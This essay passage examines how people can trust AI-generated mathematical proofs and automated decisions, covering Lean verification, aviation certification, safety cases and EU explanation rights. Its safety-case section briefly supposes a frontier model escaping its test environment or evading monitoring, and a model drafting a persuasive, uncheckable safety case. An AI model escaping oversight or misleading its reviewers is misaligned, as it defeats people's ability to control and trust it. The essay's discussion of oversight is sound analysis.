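### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The mathematical papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 show how hard it is to judge results by their origin. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, with 377 new results. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that a family consists of a main result, its consequences and sometimes an alternative proof, so one result can take up several manuscripts. A few families presumably contain more than one main result. Three withdrawals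 then left 719 manuscripts. Understanding AI reports 706 results, which doesn't match any of these counts.

At first, only 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with machine-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the remaining 220 or so, people had to rely on a readable paper or on OpenAI's word. Even the Lean proofs needed more work, since nobody had yet run the stricter tests on many of them, as Buzzard pointed out in November.

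The sign error behind the three withdrawals was in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae credits outside experts. Infobae adds that some of the other corrections were for mistakes that had invalidated the papers' conclusions.

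thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argued that OpenAI's checking must have been good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found so few. This would be a strong argument if they had read the papers carefully. But thezvi was writing within days of the release, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. The author of Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) had a colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and found seven of interest, with only one formally verified.

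Even if a careful check of 30 unformalised results, chosen at random, found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, or about 20 of the 220. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI's record on these problems is also incomplete. The company posed about 4,000 problems and hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. It matters a lot whether the model reported failure on those or produced wrong proofs that OpenAI filtered out. Suppose it returned 350 correct proofs and 1,000 wrong ones. If OpenAI's checks caught 98 per cent of the wrong ones, 20 of the 370 published proofs would be wrong, or about 5 per cent. If the checks caught 90 per cent, 100 of 450 would be wrong, or about 22 per cent. The published results therefore depend on the quality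 of both the model and the filter, and outsiders haven't seen either one.

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It published neither the prompts nor the model's name, although its advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose both. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as "unverified" until they can use the model to replicate the results. A proof of inference could in principle show that a certain model produced a paper from a certain prompt. But the average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, far more than the published proof systems have handled. Such a proof also couldn't show how many failed attempts OpenAI threw away.

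If a theorem has a valid Lean proof of the right formal statement, people don't need to know how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how many prompts it needed, to judge whether the theorem is true. This information matters a great deal for results without such a proof.

### Sources with something to gain

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to Maier, he called the cynical interpretation of the timing false in his note. Torres quotes him as saying the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Outsiders can't check his account, but they don't need to in order to believe the theorem. Someone who thinks he timed the announcement to help the share price has as much reason to accept the checkers' verdict as someone who trusts him completely.

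OpenAI also stood to benefit from good news, since it was negotiating to raise at least $30 billion when it released the October manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both companies.

A source with a stake in a result can mislead people even when the mathematics is correct. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Checking all ten solutions by machine wouldn't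 have revealed the mistake, which was the claim that nobody had solved the problems before.

Something similar happened in August 2026 with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came with a Lean certificate for every result. OpenAI's initial press release said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The certificates didn't help settle who deserved credit.

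Formal proofs also can't show how much of the work an AI system did. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, credits Claude with the decisive idea in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic's investors probably care more about Claude's contribution than about the theorem, but their main evidence for it is his word. The Lean code would be equally valid if he had thought of the idea himself.

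## What mathematics, engineering and law accept when nobody can audit

A valid Lean proof can give people enough reason to believe a theorem without settling who deserves credit for it. How much further justification they should ask for depends on what they need it for. A mathematician wants to know whether to believe a claim, an airline has to decide whether to rely on a system, and a bank may have to justify its decision to someone whose loan it refused.

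### How mathematicians came to accept the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that nobody can pack equal balls more densely than grocers stack oranges, an arrangement that fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, which consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results, according to experimentalmath.info. Mathematicians had reason to be careful with it, because five years earlier Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a 100-page proof in which others soon found errors.

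*A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* recounts that the twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* did most of the reviewing in a three-year seminar in Hungary. They checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but Cambridge University Press reports that they didn't have the time or energy to check everything. An editor told Hales that the referees couldn't certify the proof and never would, because they were exhausted.

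The referees were still 99 per cent certain, which would be enough for most decisions. Mathematicians want more because they build theorems on other theorems. If a proof relied on 100 earlier results, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 37 per cent.

The journal published the proof anyway. It also announced that referees might not check the computer part of such papers line by line, and would look instead at what the authors had done to prevent errors. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission and still contained mistakes, none of which turned out to be fatal. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* lists them.

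Hales had meanwhile started a project to replace the referees with a formal proof. He and 21 collaborators finished it in 2014 and published it in 2017. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years for 500,000 lines. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 12 or 13 lines an hour. Anthropic's agents produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines an hour, though AI-written proofs tend to use far more lines than they need.

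The collaborators checked even this formal proof in parts. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and carried a list of possible arrangements from one to the other as an assumption. They checked a large collection of inequalities in separate runs, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Somebody had to confirm that the parts fitted together, but that was a much smaller job than the check the referees had been unable to complete.

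### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard's blog post of 12 November 2026, which recommends asking four questions, is the closest thing mathematicians have to a standard for refereeing AI-generated Lean code.

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?** Buzzard's example says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
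2. **Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. **Does the code prove exactly that statement?**
4. **Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?**

For the last two questions, he recommends Comparator, the program that several people ran on Alpöge's proof.

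Mathlib states the Riemann Hypothesis in two lines, and few formal statements are as easy to check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks, according to Xena.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means. One person could read them in about 16 hours at ten seconds a line, but Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

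He adds that the strongest evidence for this formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular. The theorem claims to list every finite simple group, so if a faulty definition had dropped a real one from the list, the statement would be false and have no valid proof. The argument doesn't work for mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that excludes groups it should include.

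Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw a Lean file next to the paper could easily assume it did.

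Some proofs pass only if readers accept an extra axiom, such as a published theorem that would be too hard to formalise. Jason Rute, who worked on the Kepler project, wouldn't rule out such axioms, but he wrote in December 2025 that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions for the Riemann Hypothesis. That is enough to justify believing the theorem. But none of the questions covers whether anyone understands the proof, and Buzzard takes that omission seriously. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude did it in 11 days, and he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

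### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide whether to pay a million dollars for a solution, so it asks for more than a reason to believe the solution is correct. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions.

- A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, must have published the solution.
- At least two years must have passed since then.
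- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution.
- It must answer the question in the institute's official description of the problem.

If the institute then decides that a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. To judge general acceptance, it may look at articles, conferences and awards that discuss the solution. It can also relax its journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

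The rules don't mention computers. Alpöge's code would surely satisfy experts asked only whether the result is probably correct, but posting an archive on a website falls far short of publishing in a refereed journal. If a journal published a full account in June 2027, the institute could award the prize in June 2029 at the earliest.

General acceptance is harder to judge. Mathematicians will probably accept the proof before anyone understands it, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises. The Clay Mathematics Institute seems to want understanding to come before acceptance. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It describes the principles behind the rules as correctness and "the broad acceptance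 that flows from understanding".

The rules don't explicitly require acceptance to come from understanding, but the institute can still read them that way because they leave every important judgement to its discretion. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

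The table shows how far the main AI-assisted claims about Millennium problems had got by early December 2026.

| Claim | What its authors have released | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Lean proof without a paper | Several checkers accept it, and mathematicians are trying to understand it |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Paper and Lean proof | The theorem seems settled, but the two proofs differ |
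| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Readable but incomplete proof | No outside check when the team announced it on 20 November |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Nothing that outsiders can read | A committee is deciding what to do with the proof |

In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said OpenAI had "apparently" settled the problem. Anders Hansen, one of the mathematicians who found the mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its code, also thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. That could matter under the Clay rules, because a journal would publish the paper, but the checkers have accepted only the code. OpenAI isn't seeking the prize, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium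 Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) cites an estimate that the work cost at least ten times the value of the prize.

The later claim about Navier–Stokes leaves out the outside force that stirs the fluid in OpenAI's example. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

The Yang–Mills claim, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, has the least support. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists tries to convince itself that the proof is right. Until OpenAI releases it, outsiders' only reason to believe the claim is their trust in the company and the committee.

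Claimants have no right to learn why the institute rejected their solution, and the rules normally keep its deliberations secret for 50 years. Few people would call this unjust, since a private body may give its money to whomever it likes, but the law treats a bank's decisions very differently.

### Formal proof as evidence in aviation

Aircraft engineers have to show that people can rely on the aircraft, which takes more than proving a theorem about its software.

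Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish this, because ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of flying without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore look at how engineers developed and checked the software. The main standard, DO-178C, sets as many as 71 objectives, depending on how much harm a failure could do.

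In 2011 the standards organisation RTCA published DO-333, a supplement that lets engineers use formal proof to meet some of these objectives. For example, engineers may need to show that a function never commands the rudder to turn by more than 20 degrees. They can test thousands of sensor readings, but a proof can cover all of them. If they meet several conditions, they can use the proof in place of some tests.

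- They must write the requirement in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning.
- They must justify the claim that the method is sound, so that it never reports a requirement as proved when the software can violate it.
- They must state and justify the assumptions behind the proof.
- If the proof is about source code, they must show that its conclusion also holds for the compiled program on the aircraft.

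They must also run some tests on the actual hardware, no matter how much they have proved. Before the supplement existed, Airbus had replaced some tests of small units of code with proofs for the A380.

Engineers can rely on a tool to check the proof, so no inspector has to read every step. They may first have to qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it works as intended. The proof is then one piece of evidence among many, and people spend most of their effort on the requirements and assumptions around it.

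The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why engineers must justify their assumptions. The rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a measurement of sideways speed into a 16-bit number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value would stay small enough. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the rocket broke apart less than 40 seconds into its flight. Even a valid formal proof would not have prevented the failure if it had relied on the same assumption.

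This approach doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the millions of learned parameters in a network.

### Safety cases

The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can combine different kinds of evidence, with a formal proof supporting one part and test results or operating records supporting others.

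Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and can't just show that it followed general rules. This suits new technology, for which nobody has written good rules yet. A safety case also has to be comprehensible, so people must be able to follow the main argument even if they leave some of the evidence to machines. Alpöge's proof would fail that standard.

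In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable AI models, can continue. In principle, a developer might have to pause a run and argue, for example, that the model is still too weak to break out of its test environment, or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out both kinds of argument, along with arguments that a system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.

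The main attraction is that the developer has to justify continuing, instead of critics having to prove there is a danger. The developer would also have to write down its assumptions, which outsiders could challenge if it published the document.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

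These criticisms apply strongly to OpenAI's proposal. A company that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong incentive to continue it. There is also less evidence than there was for the Nimrod, because no similar model has decades of service behind it. The model also keeps changing as it trains, so evidence that it couldn't escape may no longer apply a month later. And if the company uses the model to help write the safety case, reviewers may get a persuasive summary of evidence they can't check.

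The proposal would still be better than no argument, as long as someone other than the developer can reject the safety case and stop the run. Otherwise, the safety case would mostly record the developer's reasons for continuing.

### The right to an explanation

Courts have to consider someone who hardly appears in a certificate or a safety case: the person the decision is about.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute went to the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

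The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency might tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

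Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company can't simply refuse on this ground. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this.

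The ruling leaves out many decisions, because the right mainly covers those that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The court had already widened the right's scope in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even if one of the lender's employees signs the refusal.

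Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the machine didn't decide alone. If someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects a person, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

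Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date seems to be unchanged. It may still have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are in the postponed chapter.

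Borrowers may not have to wait, because a separate EU directive on consumer credit entitles people to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a review by a person. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

### Proving that the rules were followed

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, proposes a different way to hold such systems to account. It argues that publishing an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Most people couldn't understand the code, and even an expert who read it couldn't be sure that the organisation had used it. Publication may also help people cheat, for example by showing them how to avoid a tax audit.

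They propose that organisations prove what they call procedural regularity, which means that they fixed the rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. For a lender, it could work like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the rule and keeps the lender from changing it unnoticed.
2. When someone applies, the lender makes a second commitment, to the data it holds about her.
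3. It sends her the decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives this result.
4. Software on her own computer checks the proof.

She never sees the rule, but she can be almost certain that the lender followed it. If the lender had made an exception for a favored applicant, it couldn't have produced a valid proof.

Procedural regularity can be hard to guarantee. In 2011 the American government had to cancel the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had caused about 90 per cent of the winners to come from the first two days of the application period. Some 22,000 people had already learned they had won. Kroll and colleagues describe how a government could prove that such a draw was random.

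Proof that a lender followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is fair. A court or regulator could still unseal the rule and examine it. The lender could also prove that the rule has further properties, such as never using an applicant's religion, but somebody has to decide which properties to ask for.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender gives applicants points under this secret rule:

- 10 points for every 100 euros a month left over after existing debt payments
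- 5 points for every year at the current address
- minus 60 points for each missed payment in the past two years

It approves anyone with at least 200 points. Marta has 1,900 euros left each month and has lived at the same address for eight years. A credit agency has recorded one missed payment against her. Her score is

190 + 40 − 60 = 170,

so the lender refuses the loan and sends her a zero-knowledge proof. Her computer accepts it.

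The proof gives Marta very good reason to believe that the lender fixed its rule before she applied and that this rule, applied to the data on file, leads to a refusal. No employee rejected her because of her accent. If other applicants can see that their proofs refer to the same commitment, they also know that the lender didn't keep a harsher rule for her.

But the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, Marta would have scored 230 points and got the loan. The proof is still valid, because it shows only what follows from the recorded data. She can use her right of access under the GDPR to see what the lender holds about her, and she may notice the mistake. But with only the proof, she wouldn't know that she was refused because of this one entry, or that she had any reason to look for a mistake.

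Marta also can't challenge a rule she hasn't seen. She gets 40 points for her address, while a woman who moved to the country a year ago gets 5 and would need another 350 euros a month to make up the difference. This may be unlawful discrimination if the lender can't justify it, but neither woman could argue that from a proof that hides the rule. And if the missed payment had been Marta's, she couldn't have explained that she was in hospital, because the rule doesn't take such reasons into account.

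The lender remains responsible for its decision, whatever the software proved. The table shows what Marta could probably expect under EU law, depending on what had gone wrong.

| Error | Does the proof reveal it? | Who has to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software departed from the committed rule | Yes, no valid proof exists | The lender |
| The agency recorded another person's missed payment | No | The agency must correct its record, and the lender should reconsider |
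| The directors wanted to count missed payments for one year, but the programmers entered two | No | The lender |
| The points for addresses discriminate unlawfully | No | The lender |
| The proof-checking software has a bug | No | The lender, which may have a claim against its supplier |

The programmers' mistake is another case of a formal statement that does not faithfully express what people intended. The lender proved that it had followed its code, but its directors might sincerely tell a court that it had followed their policy.

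If Marta wants compensation under the GDPR, she has to show that a breach of the law harmed her. A company can escape liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. The certificate could help the lender do this because it shows that the mistake came from the data, but the agency couldn't use it in the same way.

### Should people demand an explanation when they have a certificate?

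If the only question is whether to believe a theorem, the case for insisting on an explanation is weak. Mathematicians have good reasons to want one anyway, but the facts about the Riemann Hypothesis stay the same without it, and nobody has to accept a more limited life because of a proof they can't follow.

Marta's case is different because the certificate covers so little of what could have gone wrong. With an explanation, she would have known which entry to check, and the newcomer would have had something to argue about. An explanation may also matter for its own sake, because many people feel that an institution with power over them owes them reasons they can understand, even when its decision is right.

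There are serious arguments against a right to explanation. An explanation can be false and still raise people's trust in a decision. An applicant who knows the rule may game it, such as by borrowing from a friend so the debt doesn't show. If the lender has to use a rule simple enough to explain, it may predict less accurately and refuse more people who would have repaid. This objection resembles the argument for judging medical AI by its accuracy. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that a right to explanation puts the work on individuals, who seldom have the time or knowledge to use it. They preferred better design and stronger oversight.

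These are good objections to vague or invented explanations, and to publishing the whole rule. They are weaker against the kind of explanation that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, which tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. The lender could write to Marta, "We would have approved your loan if our records had shown no missed payment." That single sentence reveals very little of the rule, and it closely resembles what the EU court later suggested.

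Marta doesn't have to take that sentence on trust either. The lender can change the one entry, apply the committed rule again, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the result is an approval. If it had refused her because of her address, it couldn't produce that proof. She would have an explanation she can understand and proof that it matches the rule the lender applied.

The lender could still choose which explanation to give. Marta would also have got the loan with another 300 euros a month, and if she were told only that, she might look for a better-paid job instead of checking her record. A regulator could therefore require lenders to mention every recorded fault that was enough to change the result. The newcomer would learn that a longer stay at her address would have helped, but she would still need a court or a regulator to say whether the lender may consider how long she has lived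 there.
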